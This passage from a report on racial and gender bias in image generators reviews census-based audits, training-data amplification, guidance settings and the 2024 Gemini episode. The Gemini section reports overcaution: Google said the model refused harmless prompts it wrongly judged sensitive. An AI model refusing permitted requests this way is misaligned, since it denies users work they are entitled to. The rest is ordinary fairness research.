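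TVD ≥ 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 87% implies a distance of at least 0.74 between the "criminal" and "innocent" pictures, and 71% implies at least 0.41. Both figures are rough, because accuracy varied by around 12 points between runs. The distance covers every difference between the pictures, including expression, hair and clothing. The test therefore shows that the models depicted criminals differently from innocent people, but not which features differed. Since every request named a race, the test also can't show which race the models would give a criminal when the request doesn't specify one.

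Refusals probably had little effect on this result, because both models carried out more than 97% of the requests about criminal records. Refusals were more common in the paper's main experiment, which asked for people who looked gay or straight. There, GPT's model still refused 17% to 30% of requests after five tries, depending on the set of faces, and requests for Asian or Hispanic people were refused more often than requests for Black or white people.

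Selective refusal could mislead an audit that only counts faces. Suppose a model would draw 40 Black and 60 white people for 100 requests but blocks three-quarters of the pictures of Black people. The auditor would receive 10 Black and 60 white faces, a Black share of 14%, and might conclude that the model avoids linking Black people with crime. The refusals would hide that association without removing it, so auditors need to record them alongside the pictures.

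## Generated pictures of workers, places and surnames compared with official statistics

Governments count workers by occupation and residents by city, and the US Census Bureau also counts people by surname. Auditors can therefore compare generated pictures of nurses, or of people from Baltimore, with fairly precise figures, whereas no official record covers everyone who steals. Auditors still have to decide which nurses to count, because prompts seldom specify where the nurse works.

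### Early audits of occupations

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023), by Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft, compares American labour statistics, Google image search results, and pictures from two now-obsolete generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion.

The share of women in DALL-E 2's pictures was within five percentage points of the American figure for only 8 of 43 occupations, and for only 7 in Stable Diffusion's. Smith and colleagues repeat the count of 8 in a passage about women and minorities without saying that it covers only the share of women, so a reader could easily take it for a finding about race.

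Naik and Nushi used only 50 pictures per occupation, so even a perfectly accurate generator would have failed this test fairly often. If half the workers in a job are women, such a generator would fall outside the five-point band by chance about 48% of the time. But on average it would still have passed for more than 20 of the 43 occupations, so chance alone does not explain the low scores.

Across jobs, the share of women in the pictures correlated with their share in the labour statistics, at 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. But both models exaggerated the gender imbalances. DALL-E 2 generated almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion generated almost no men as nurses or housekeepers.

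Image search results were closer to the statistics than generated pictures were. An earlier study that Naik and Nushi cite found that if women made up 50% of an occupation, they would make up about 45% of the people in its search results. Search results are also skewed, so they aren't a standard of accuracy, but they show what users would have got from the older tool.

DALL-E 2 generated no pictures of Black people for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion generated none for 37%. Small samples can't explain this, because if 10% of the workers in a job are Black, only about one in 200 sets of 50 pictures from an accurate generator would include no Black people.

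DALL-E 2 also underrepresented white people by more than 50% among nurses, housekeepers and childcare workers. Mismatched categories probably account for part of this gap, because the people who labelled the pictures had to choose between white and Latino, while the labour statistics count most Hispanic workers as white.

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues compared generated pictures of workers with US labour statistics without giving any picture a racial label. They first generated pictures from prompts that named a person's ethnicity and gender, and used software to sort them into 24 clusters of similar images. They then checked which clusters the pictures of workers in 146 occupations resembled. In the fifth of occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1% of American workers were Black, but only 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 4.5% of DALL-E 2's fell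 into clusters associated with Black people. DALL-E 2's share was between 3.4% and 5.3% in every fifth, so it drew few Black people whatever the job. Because a cluster is not a racial group, differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Later audits tested newer models, though not always with larger samples. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) covered five generators, including Google's Imagen 4 and xAI's Grok-2, with about ten pictures for each occupation and prompt style. Its annotators labeled race only as Asian, Black or white, so the results don't measure how often the models depict Latinos.

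### How the Virginia audit works

Mucher and colleagues at the University of Virginia used a wider range of prompts in their 2026 audit. They wrote one prompt for each of 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, and generated 100 pictures per prompt. They call these three categories proxies for race, meaning that they correlate with race without naming it. Typical prompts include "a person from" followed by a city, or "a person with the last name" followed by a surname such as Chen. The rest of the wording is always the same and specifies an ID-style portrait of one person with a neutral expression and a clean background.

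The team tested three image models built for speed and low cost: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo (2024), Google's Imagen 4 Fast (2025), and Flux Schnell (2024) from the German company Black Forest Labs. The team mainly wanted to try out the method, and the same companies' slower models may behave differently.

Others can now repeat the audit with the University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, a web page that generates the full set of 15,000 pictures. Each run takes hours and can use any model available on Replicate, a paid hosting service.

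All the baselines come from the US Census Bureau, but the surname figures (2010) are older than those for occupations (2022) and places (2024).

For each racial group, the team sampled prompts from the occupations, places and surnames in which that group was most highly represented. This is a good test of whether a model responds to the proxy at all, since a model that draws the same mix of people for every prompt will do badly.

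The choice of prompts also affects the average distance. Suppose a model never draws Black people but is otherwise accurate. Its total variation distance would be 0.05 for a profession that is 5% Black and 0.60 for a city that is 60% Black. The model would average about 0.33 in an audit with equal numbers of such professions and cities, but about 0.1 if nine in ten prompts were professions. The averages from the Virginia audit are therefore useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but they don't show how far a model would be from the census on the prompts people usually type.

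### Distances from the census

The table gives each model's average total variation distance from the census figures.

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| All 150 prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

To match the census, about 31 of every 100 people in the pictures from Flux and Imagen would have to belong to a different group, as would about 45 of every 100 in the pictures from Stable Diffusion. Sampling error accounts for only a small part of these mismatches with the census.

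Flux and Imagen are effectively tied, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Those intervals are about 0.01 wide, which is too narrow to include the variation between prompts. If the 150 prompts were a random sample from a larger set, the interval for Flux would be about 0.06 wide. Stable Diffusion would still be clearly further from the census than the other two.

Models with similar averages can make different errors. All three models drew too few Black people. Flux and Imagen drew too many white people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few white and Hispanic people and often too many Asian people.

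Imagen underrepresented Black people the most. Gemini, which labelled the pictures, classified only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 as Black, or about 1.1%. For every prompt where the census figure was above 5% Black, Imagen's share was lower than the census figure. The gaps were largest for places and surnames where more than 40% of people are Black.

For the typical prompt "a person from Baltimore", Imagen drew a much larger share of white people and a much smaller share of Black people than live in the city. It overrepresented white people much more than the other two models did.

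For the surnames Schmidt, Chen and Kim, all three models had distances below 0.1. For Charles, a surname with a fairly large Black share, and for similar names, all three drew too few Black people. Mucher and colleagues note that the models did best with surnames clearly linked to a national origin. The captions in the training data probably connect Chen with East Asian faces, while Black and white Americans share names such as Charles, which makes those names a weaker clue to race. The team did not test this explanation.

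Stable Diffusion drew too many Asians as chief executives and actors but too few as nail technicians, a job in which many American workers are Asian. An auditor who tested only one of these occupations could have concluded that the model generally draws too many Asians, or too few.

The models did well on software developers, where their three distances added up to only 0.25. The team says these pictures show few Black and Hispanic people because few work in the field.

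Imagen was the only model that consistently overrepresented Hispanic people for place prompts, but this result is doubtful because Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when human reviewers called them white. Some of the surplus faces labelled Hispanic may therefore be white, which would make Imagen's pictures even whiter than reported.

### Skin tone and sameness

Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, but its pictures had the widest range of skin tones and were the darkest on average. Imagen's were the lightest and most uniform. The team measured the range of skin tones with ΔE2000, a formula that estimates how different two colours look to the human eye.

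This is partly because Imagen generated so few Black people, but its Black, Asian and Hispanic faces were also lighter than the other models'. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), pictures labelled Black averaged 50.1 for Imagen, 48.0 for Flux and 31.5 for Stable Diffusion.

These findings are compatible because the census counts people by race, not skin tone. A generator could match the Black share of every city's population and still show every Black person with light skin. Auditors who only compared racial shares with the census would miss this.

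Stable Diffusion's pictures were less varied than Imagen's or Flux's in other ways. The team converted each picture into a list of numbers describing its content and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity was 0.614 for Stable Diffusion, 0.592 for Imagen and 0.500 for Flux. Stable Diffusion's faces were also the most alike. In one pair, a person from Oakland and a person from Queens had a facial similarity of 0.838.

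In all three models, pictures labelled Black resembled one another more than pictures within any other racial group did. The team treats this similarity as a possible sign of stereotyping. The similarity would remain even if a model drew the right number of Black people.

Flux also tended to draw Black people with lighter skin when the prompt named an occupation than when it named a place or a surname. Skin tone was not significantly related, in the statistical sense, to an occupation's median earnings. Black nail technicians and nursing assistants were among those drawn with lighter skin, although these jobs pay little.

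### Which population a prompt refers to

The Virginia team compared every prompt with an American population. Other readings are possible for most of them, as the following examples show.

| Prompt | Baseline used | Another possible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A person from Baltimore | The city's residents | Residents of the city and its suburbs |
| A person with the last name Charles | Americans with that surname | Everyone in the world with that surname |
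| A person who works as a CEO | American chief executives | Chief executives in the user's country, or worldwide |

The baseline is least disputable when a prompt names a place, but it still depends on where the boundary is drawn. Baltimore's suburbs have a smaller Black share than the city, and people who live there may well say they are from Baltimore. Suppose, with invented figures, that the city is 60% Black, the metropolitan area is 30% Black, and 35% of the people a model draws are Black. The model's share is then 25 points below the city's but 5 points above the metropolitan area's. The choice of boundary can't explain Imagen's results, because it drew hardly any Black people for any place.

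Occupations are more ambiguous. A user in Lagos who asks for a picture of a chief executive probably isn't thinking of an American. But nobody publishes the racial makeup of the world's chief executives, and many countries don't record race at all. American statistics are often the only detailed ones available, which is a practical reason to use them but little evidence of what the user meant.

Mucher and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the country. They note that Asians make up a much larger share of the world's population than of the US population, so a global baseline would be closer to what Stable Diffusion generated.

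The audit of eight Western and Chinese models by Wei and colleagues offers some support for this. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Flux Schnell were almost equally far from the world's racial shares, at 0.23 and 0.24. In the Virginia audit, Stable Diffusion was much further than Flux from the American figures used as the baseline. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two audits tested different versions of Stable Diffusion and used different prompts and racial groups. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the same pictures with both baselines.

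A global baseline also makes sense for only some of the prompts. It fits occupations best, because those prompts don't specify a country. It doesn't fit American places, where Stable Diffusion's average distance was 0.412, because the world's population is irrelevant to who lives in Oakland. It probably doesn't fit mainly American surnames either.

The baseline also depends on who counts as Asian. The American census includes people of Indian origin, while Wei and colleagues put India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, in their "Others" group. A global baseline that followed the American definition would therefore contain many more Asians, and the same Stable Diffusion pictures could show too few Asians instead of too many.

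Global shares are also less precise than national ones, because Wei and colleagues had to estimate them mostly from regional totals. They placed Latin America in "Others", which leaves Black Brazilians out of the Black share, so their global estimate of 16.9% Black is probably somewhat too low.

A third possible baseline is the population the developer expects to serve, as in the regional comparison by Wei and colleagues. Most of the Chinese models generated a smaller share of Asian faces than the Asian share of China's population.

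When Wei and colleagues translated their prompts into Chinese, the share of white faces rose in three models (Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1). One might expect the opposite, since someone who writes in Chinese is more likely to want a picture of a Chinese person.

A model's country of origin was a poor guide to the race of the faces it generated. Wei and colleagues averaged the racial shares of the four Western models and of the four Chinese ones, and found a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.023 between the two averages. Models within each group differed much more, with a mean divergence between individual models of 0.306 among the Western ones and 0.464 among the Chinese ones. A Chinese school might still reasonably want to know how closely the racial mix in a model's pictures matches China's population, but it can't assume that a Chinese model will match better.

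### The legal argument for census baselines

Mucher and colleagues designed their audit with American law in mind. They expect schools and other public bodies to need evidence about racial bias when they buy AI systems, and they argue that comparing a model's pictures with the census is legally safer than requiring the model to meet a fixed racial target.

Their first concern is racial balancing, or adjusting the representation of groups to match the surrounding community. They cite *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious university admissions and called such balancing "patently unconstitutional".

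Their second concern is free speech. A public body that required an AI company's pictures to show certain shares of each race might be forcing the company to express a message. A court would allow the requirement only if it served a compelling public interest and went no further than necessary, which is a hard test to pass.

The team considers publishing measurements less risky. They contrast two cases about online platforms. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court objected to a California law that made companies assess whether their content might harm children. In a 2025 case from Texas, a federal court declined to block a rule that made platforms disclose how their algorithms work. The team considers an audit more like the second case, since it reports facts about a system's output without asking the company for an opinion. They say only that audits are "arguably" permitted,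 and they cite no ruling on an image generator.

An audit has to sort pictures by race, which could look like the kind of classification that courts distrust. The team answers that the constitutional rule protects people from being treated differently because of their race, whereas an audit classifies pictures to investigate. Courts accept similar investigations in housing and employment, and New York City requires employers' automated hiring tools to have a yearly bias audit.

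The proxies come from discrimination law too. Courts and agencies have treated bias against "ethnic" names as possible evidence of hiring discrimination, and the refusal of mortgages in certain neighbourhoods as possible evidence of lending discrimination. Courts also examine oddly shaped voting districts that separate Black neighbourhoods from white ones. These precedents support using surnames and places as proxies for race, but none uses occupation, so the legal basis is weaker for the occupation prompts, which make up a third of the total.

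A larger difference is that a generated picture of a person from Baltimore involves no real applicant, whereas in a mortgage case the neighbourhood helps to show that a lender treated real applicants unfairly. The precedents give auditors a good reason to test these prompts, but they don't establish that an unrepresentative picture breaks the law.

Using the census as a baseline does not avoid the problem of racial balancing either. The team itself describes balancing as making proportions mirror those of the surrounding community, and a census baseline consists of those proportions. A school district that refused to buy any model with a distance above 0.2 from the census would be imposing a demographic target, just as it would if it demanded equal shares. The legal protection comes from measuring the distance without requiring a result, which a district could also do with equal shares.

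The argument also applies only to what American public bodies may demand, so it gives a private company no legal reason to prefer the census when setting a target for its own model.

### Whether a census comparison is neutral

Mucher and colleagues write that their method works "without relying on implicit normative definitions of fairness". They set no pass mark and say they do not advocate demographic accuracy as the preferred benchmark. They leave it to schools, companies and other institutions to decide what counts as fair.

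This is partly right. One can check whether Black people make up a smaller share of the people in Imagen's pictures of Baltimore than of the city's population without deciding what the pictures should look like. People who want accurate pictures and people who want equal shares for each racial group can both use this comparison.

The team had to choose what to compare the pictures with. It used figures for the United States rather than the world, and for the profession rather than the general population. It also chose the racial categories and weighted occupations, places and surnames equally in the overall average. Other choices could have changed the result, including which model ranked last. The team comes close to admitting this when it says that total variation distance "requires assumptions about the desired distribution".

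The team also goes beyond measurement when it calls the census data "ground truth" and describes departures from them as distortions. A reader who sees one model at 0.310 and another at 0.452 will naturally think the first is better, although the team never says so.

Smith and colleagues argue that treating a match with real-world statistics as fair is a value judgement, and they ask auditors to explain why they chose a target and what it would sacrifice. By this standard, the Virginia team defends its choice more fully than most, but it mainly discusses what the law permits and says less about why pictures should resemble the census.

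The team gives the example of American lawyers, about 5% of whom are Black, according to the American Bar Association. A generator that matched this figure would get a perfect score, but it would repeat the results of a long history of exclusion from the profession.

The paper opens with an imaginary third-grader who asks her school's AI system for a lawyer six times and gets a series of white men. If 5% of lawyers are Black, an accurate generator would still show no Black lawyer in six pictures about 74% of the time. She would need to request 59 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

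Better statistics can't fix the problem, since the statistics in this example are correct. Naik and Nushi likewise wrote in 2023 that a model can match the labour figures and still be unfair, because the real distribution is biased too. They added that a match shows only that the model isn't making the bias worse.

A close match with official statistics may not show that a model has learned anything about an occupation. Imagen was most accurate about Black people in occupations where their census share was low, such as information systems managers. It generated hardly any Black people for any prompt, so it would have been close to the census in every such occupation. Exclusion in the real workforce therefore made Imagen look more accurate than it would have if the workforce were more integrated.

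A school that relied on the overall averages would prefer Flux or Imagen to Stable Diffusion. But of the three models, Imagen generates the fewest Black people and the lightest skin tones.

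## Stable Diffusion's pictures compared with its training data

Official statistics can show that generated pictures differ from the world, but not whether the difference came from the model or its training data. Bloomberg's reporters concluded that Stable Diffusion amplified bias because dark-skinned people made up a larger share of the prisoners it drew than of actual American prisoners. If the web pictures it learned from already showed mostly dark-skinned prisoners, the model may have reproduced that bias without amplifying it. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to the comparisons by Bianchi and colleagues, which used real-world figures and so could not distinguish amplifying a bias from replicating it.

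Comparing Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training data can show whether the model only copies a racial skew from the data or adds to it. The developer needs different data if the model only copies the skew, but has to change how the model learns or generates pictures if it adds to it.

### How to measure amplification

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2024) provides the most detailed comparison of this kind, covering Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. It studies gender, not race, so its figures don't show how much racial skew the model adds, but the problem it describes could affect a study of race just as much.

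For each occupation, they calculated bias amplification as:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A is T − G, where T is the percentage of women in the training images and G is the percentage in the generated pictures. If women are 30% of the training images and 20% of the generated ones, A is 10 points. A negative value means that the model reduced the skew.

When both percentages are on the same side of 50, the 50 cancels out and A is the size of the change. But if women make up 40% of the training images and 60% of the generated ones, A is zero despite a change of 20 points. Seshadri and colleagues therefore left out occupations whose two percentages were on opposite sides of 50.

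This hides some of the largest changes. Women were 65.2% of the supervisors in the training images, but only 4.8% to 18.3% of those that version 1.4 generated, depending on the prompt. In nine of the 62 occupations, the majority switched from women to men or from men to women under every prompt.

An auditor could extend the formula to several racial groups by replacing the distance from 50 with the total variation distance from equal shares. For the invented doctors in the first section, that distance is 0.45 for the output and 0.53 for the training images, so amplification is −0.08.

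### The first result

LAION, the web dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, has no labels for occupation, so Seshadri and colleagues searched its captions for each job title and randomly sampled 500 matching images. They then generated 500 pictures of each occupation with each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work.

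To label gender, the researchers kept pictures with a single face and used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare each one with "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". They dropped any picture for which CLIP's confidence was below 90%. Seven people checked 200 of the images, and CLIP's labels matched their majority vote 98% of the time. Race labels would be much noisier, because people often disagree about who looks Hispanic.

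On average, the pictures from version 1.4 were 12.57 points further from an even split than the training images were. By this measure, the model considerably amplified the skew in its data.

### Captions that mention gender

The test prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of captions for women indicated gender, compared with 30% for men.

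In the published figures for mechanics, women were 17.6% of those in the training images and 1.6% of those generated from the prompt for a face. These shares are 32.4 and 48.4 points from 50%, so amplification was 16 points. Removing the training images whose captions indicate gender leaves 32% of the women and 70% of the men. Women's share of the training images then falls to about 9%, and amplification to about 7 points, although the generated images are the same.

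Training captions also differ from prompts in what they describe. Captions with the word "president" covered the heads of companies, sports bodies and charities, while the model usually drew the leader of a country. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the random sample with the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, which they found using software that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. The table shows the average amplification, in percentage points, for each choice of training images.

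| Training images used as the baseline | Version 1.4, face prompt | Version 1.4, all four prompts | Version 1.5, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the job | 10.24 | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions without gender information | 6.49 | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 3.59 | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Similar captions without gender information | 1.11 | 4.35 | 3.59 |

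Matching the captions in both ways removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification varied by prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 8.72 points with the portrait prompt and 1.11 points with the face prompt, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The researchers also used the original training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. Much of that is unsurprising, because when a caption specifies gender, as in "female mechanic", the model only has to follow it, which it did 98% of the time. Captions without gender information are a harder test, but amplification there was still only 2.05 points. Paraphrased captions gave similar results, so the model was probably not just reproducing memorised pictures.

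The paper's opening illustration makes the correction look more complete than it was. It shows women as 25% of engineers in the training images, 10% in the training images without gender information and 10% in the generated pictures, so no amplification remains. In the detailed results for version 1.4, the figures are 20.6% for the training images and 2.6% for the pictures from the face prompt. Against a baseline of 10%, 2.6% would still be an amplification of about 7 points.

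Small changes in the prompt can reverse the result. Women were 29.2% of attorneys in the training images. In version 1.4's images, they were 9.4% for "a portrait photo of an attorney", which amplified the imbalance by 19.8 points, but 42.8% for "a photo of the face of an attorney", which reduced it by 13.6 points. When the prompt described an attorney "at work", 65.1% were women.

The correction doesn't help someone who types "mechanic" and gets almost no women, but it suggests a cause: captions that give a job title without mentioning gender usually accompany pictures of the more common gender. Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people use.

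The same mismatch may occur with race. Seshadri and colleagues quote a training caption that describes an "African american woman mechanic". If caption writers mention race mainly when someone isn't white, the images whose captions leave it out will be whiter than the full set, and comparing generated images with the full set will exaggerate racial amplification. They did not test this.

### Race in the training images

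Studying race in the training data requires racial labels for the images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) produced such labels for an earlier and smaller LAION collection of 400 million images in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their software found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label.

The classifier sorted images into seven racial categories, with another label for unclear cases. To build it, the researchers searched the captions for words related to each category, had three AI models label a million images per category, and trained the classifier on the images where all three models agreed. It was right 87.4% of the time on similar images, but those were the easier cases. On a separate set of 648 images, its agreement with two human annotators averaged a kappa of 0.638. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at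 0.654.

About 28% of the people were white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The race of more than half was unclear, often because the picture showed too little of them. Without them, the white share is 56% or more, consistent with the 50 to 60% that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found in LAION-5B.

Girrbach and colleagues also looked at images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with the whole collection, the share of Middle Eastern people in these images was 206% higher, the share of Black people was 51% higher, and the share of white people was 22% lower. Auditors can use these shares as a baseline for insults and crimes that no official record covers.

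By a rough calculation from these figures, white people still made up about 45% of the people in the crime-related images and Black people a little over 20%. A model that copied those shares would not draw mostly Black criminals. But the figures combine many words, and the shares for any one word could be very different.

The researchers then tested how well the data predict a model's gender skew. They used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures for each of several thousand words for people. For each word, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in LAION images whose captions used that word. A straight line through the results explained 63 to 64% of the variation between words.

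Words with more men in the training images also tend to produce more men in the pictures, but the 64% figure doesn't measure how much the model amplifies imbalances in its data. A model that doubled every imbalance would also fit a straight line perfectly, so the figure doesn't mean that the data caused 64% of the skew and the model added the rest. The two versions of Stable Diffusion also learned from parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers only expect to resemble the collection they labelled.

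The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't white. So even with 200 million labelled people, the study gives no figure for how much of the racial skew in Stable Diffusion's pictures is explained by its training data.

### Models that take no prompt

Smaller models that generate faces without a prompt avoid the caption problem, and two older studies used them to measure race directly. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained an older type of generator on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 80%, 50% and 20% Black, with the rest white. Online workers labelled 1,000 faces from each model. In every case, the racial shares in the generated faces matched those in the training set within the margin of error, which was about 3 points, so the test could have missed a small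 change.

In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained a diffusion model, the same type of model as Stable Diffusion, on 28,760 faces, of which 57.5% were white and 42.5% Black. Of the faces it generated, 66% were white and 34% Black, an increase of 8.5 points in the white share. Their race classifier mislabeled 3% of real faces, so its errors could explain at most about 3 of those points unless it did worse on generated faces.

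Zhang and colleagues later found much smaller changes in diffusion models that don't use prompts. They trained one on celebrity photographs labeled for 40 features, generated 10,000 faces and ran the same classifier on the real and generated faces. The average change was 0.71 points for clear-cut features, such as eyeglasses, and 3.25 points for features that come in degrees, such as looking young.

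They attribute the difference to where the classifier draws its line. Suppose a model makes every face look very slightly younger. Many real faces are close to the line between "young" and "not young", so this would move a lot of them across it. Hardly any faces are on the border between wearing glasses and not wearing them, so a similarly small change would move very few.

Race was not among the features they measured. But some racial categories, such as Latino and white, have no sharp boundary in appearance, so a small change in the faces could look like a large change in racial shares. This probably explains less of Perera and Patel's result, because they compared only Black and white faces, which people tell apart more reliably. They used a lighter version of the same kind of model, and Zhang and colleagues found that small models changed the shares more than large ones did.

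### Settings that change the skew

The same trained model can amplify or reduce a skew depending on how someone runs it. Most image generators have a guidance scale. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the scale sets how much to exaggerate the difference between them. A higher scale usually makes the picture match the prompt better but reduces variety.

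Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate the effect of guidance from that of the model:

total bias = (share at the chosen scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

The first bracket is the guidance bias and the second is the model bias. When the reference is the model with guidance off and the target is the training data, the model bias measures how far the model itself departs from its data.

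One test of amplification used coloured digits whose exact colour shares in the training data were known. Without guidance, the generated shares were about 2 percentage points from the training shares, and the gap widened as guidance increased. In this simple case, most of the amplification came from guidance rather than from what the model had learned.

Kim and colleagues also measured race in pictures of 33 occupations from Stable Diffusion 3. For each occupation, they compared the racial mix at five guidance scales. The largest total variation distance between any two scales averaged 0.20 across occupations. Chance probably accounts for part of this, since they used about 100 pictures at each setting and picked the largest distance. More guidance increased the largest group's share for authors, but a smaller group's share for singers and scientists.

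Truncation, a setting in the older generators that Maluleke and colleagues studied, had a more consistent effect. It pulls each face towards the average face, which improves quality but reduces variety. One of their models was trained on photographs in which 69% of the faces were white and 4% were Black. Without truncation, the faces it generated had the same shares, but strong truncation reduced the Black share to 0%. In a model trained on mostly Black faces, truncation raised the Black share.

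The number of steps also affects skew. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portraits of lawyers and found that the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as they increased the number of steps, which cut the share of women by about three-quarters. In tests with training data whose skew they knew, the output was less skewed than the data with few steps and more skewed with many.

It is hard to say which pictures show what a model has learned. Roos and colleagues suggest using a very large number of steps, while Kim and colleagues turn guidance off. Most people do neither, so an auditor who wants to know what users see should start with the default settings. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends testing several guidance scales, even for models that developers have already adjusted for fairness.

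Faster versions of a model can also differ from the original. *DefaultShift* (2026) tested 32 occupations and found that a "Turbo" version increased gender skew by 0.070 relative to its reference model, while two other fast versions hardly changed it. This matters for the Virginia audit, which tested only fast models.

### What the comparison leaves out

Developers of most commercial generators don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't compare the generated pictures with it. Kim and colleagues had this problem with Stable Diffusion 3 and the newer FLUX.2. Without a prompt, both models seemed to generate women more often than men, the opposite of what researchers have reported about web images. The developers may have rebalanced the data, but Kim and colleagues couldn't check without access to it.

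Even Stable Diffusion 1.4 is only partly open, because it processes prompts with a text encoder from CLIP, whose training data are not public. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the encoder's contribution from the image data's. Version 1.5 also had extra training on a selection of higher-quality LAION images, so the full collection may not be the right baseline for it.

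Many newer generators use a language model to interpret the user's prompt together with developer instructions that the user doesn't see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that these instructions can add assumptions about gender and other traits to a neutral prompt, and that removing them weakened the gender associations. A developer can also rewrite prompts to make the pictures more diverse. In either case, the output can differ from the training images even if the image model copies them faithfully.

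A generator that matches its training data has an amplification of zero, but that is not necessarily a good result. Women were 15% of the chief executives in the LAION sample, so a generator would score zero if 15% of the chief executives it drew were women. It would also score zero if it reproduced LAION's large white majority across its pictures of people, whether or not its users lived in a mostly white country.

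## Gemini's historical pictures and the conflict between accuracy and diversity

Developers can adjust an image generator to draw a wider range of people so that it doesn't repeat the skew in its training data. Google did this with its chatbot Gemini, which began drawing people in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users found that it drew people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms without being asked to. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people.

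Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published the next day, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had not accounted for prompts where a range was clearly inappropriate. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai called the biased responses "completely unacceptable".

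Raghavan said that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see different ethnicities, but someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Google had, in effect, applied a normative target to prompts that already determine who should appear. The natural baseline for a German regiment in 1943, for example, is the men who served in it.

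A target of equal shares for four racial groups can be fairly harmless for one prompt and absurd for another. Its total variation distance is 0.35 from the real doctors in the first section's invented country, but 0.75 from an all-white regiment. Other prompts are harder to classify, such as "a pope", which could mean the present pope, a medieval one or a character in a novel set in 2100.

### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

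In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much accuracy a model loses when someone tells it to show diverse people. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, covers 756 groups of people who took part in historical events, with 600 entries for race and 156 for gender. They couldn't test Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people, so they used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, both since superseded.

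They first asked the language model GPT-4o for famous events since 1700 in six parts of the world, and for three groups of participants in each event. They then used software to search Wikipedia for passages about who belonged to each group. GPT-4o used these passages to record which race or races were the largest in each group and which were present.

Two student volunteers checked GPT-4o's labels for 100 of the race entries and judged 92.5% of them correct. The volunteers agreed with each other perfectly, but agreement is easier when checking existing labels than when labelling from scratch.

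White people were the largest group, or one of the largest, in only 272 of the 600 race entries, so a model that draws white people by default would also often be wrong.

For each entry, the researchers asked for a picture of the faces of representative participants. They then repeated the request with a diversity instruction, either "from diverse racial groups" or a longer phrase saying that anyone could hold the role regardless of race. The classifier FairFace sorted the faces into seven racial groups. The table gives DALL-E 3's results, averaged over the two instructions. The last column converts the paper's diversity score into the number of racial groups shown beyond those in the historical record.

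| DALL-E 3, race entries | Accuracy on the largest group, in % | Accuracy on the groups present, in % | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4 | 64.9 | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 72.2 | 56.5 | 2.1 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 78.5 | 63.9 | 1.6 |
| The same, with facts a language model recalled | 78.6 | 63.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 79.6 | 69.0 | 1.0 |

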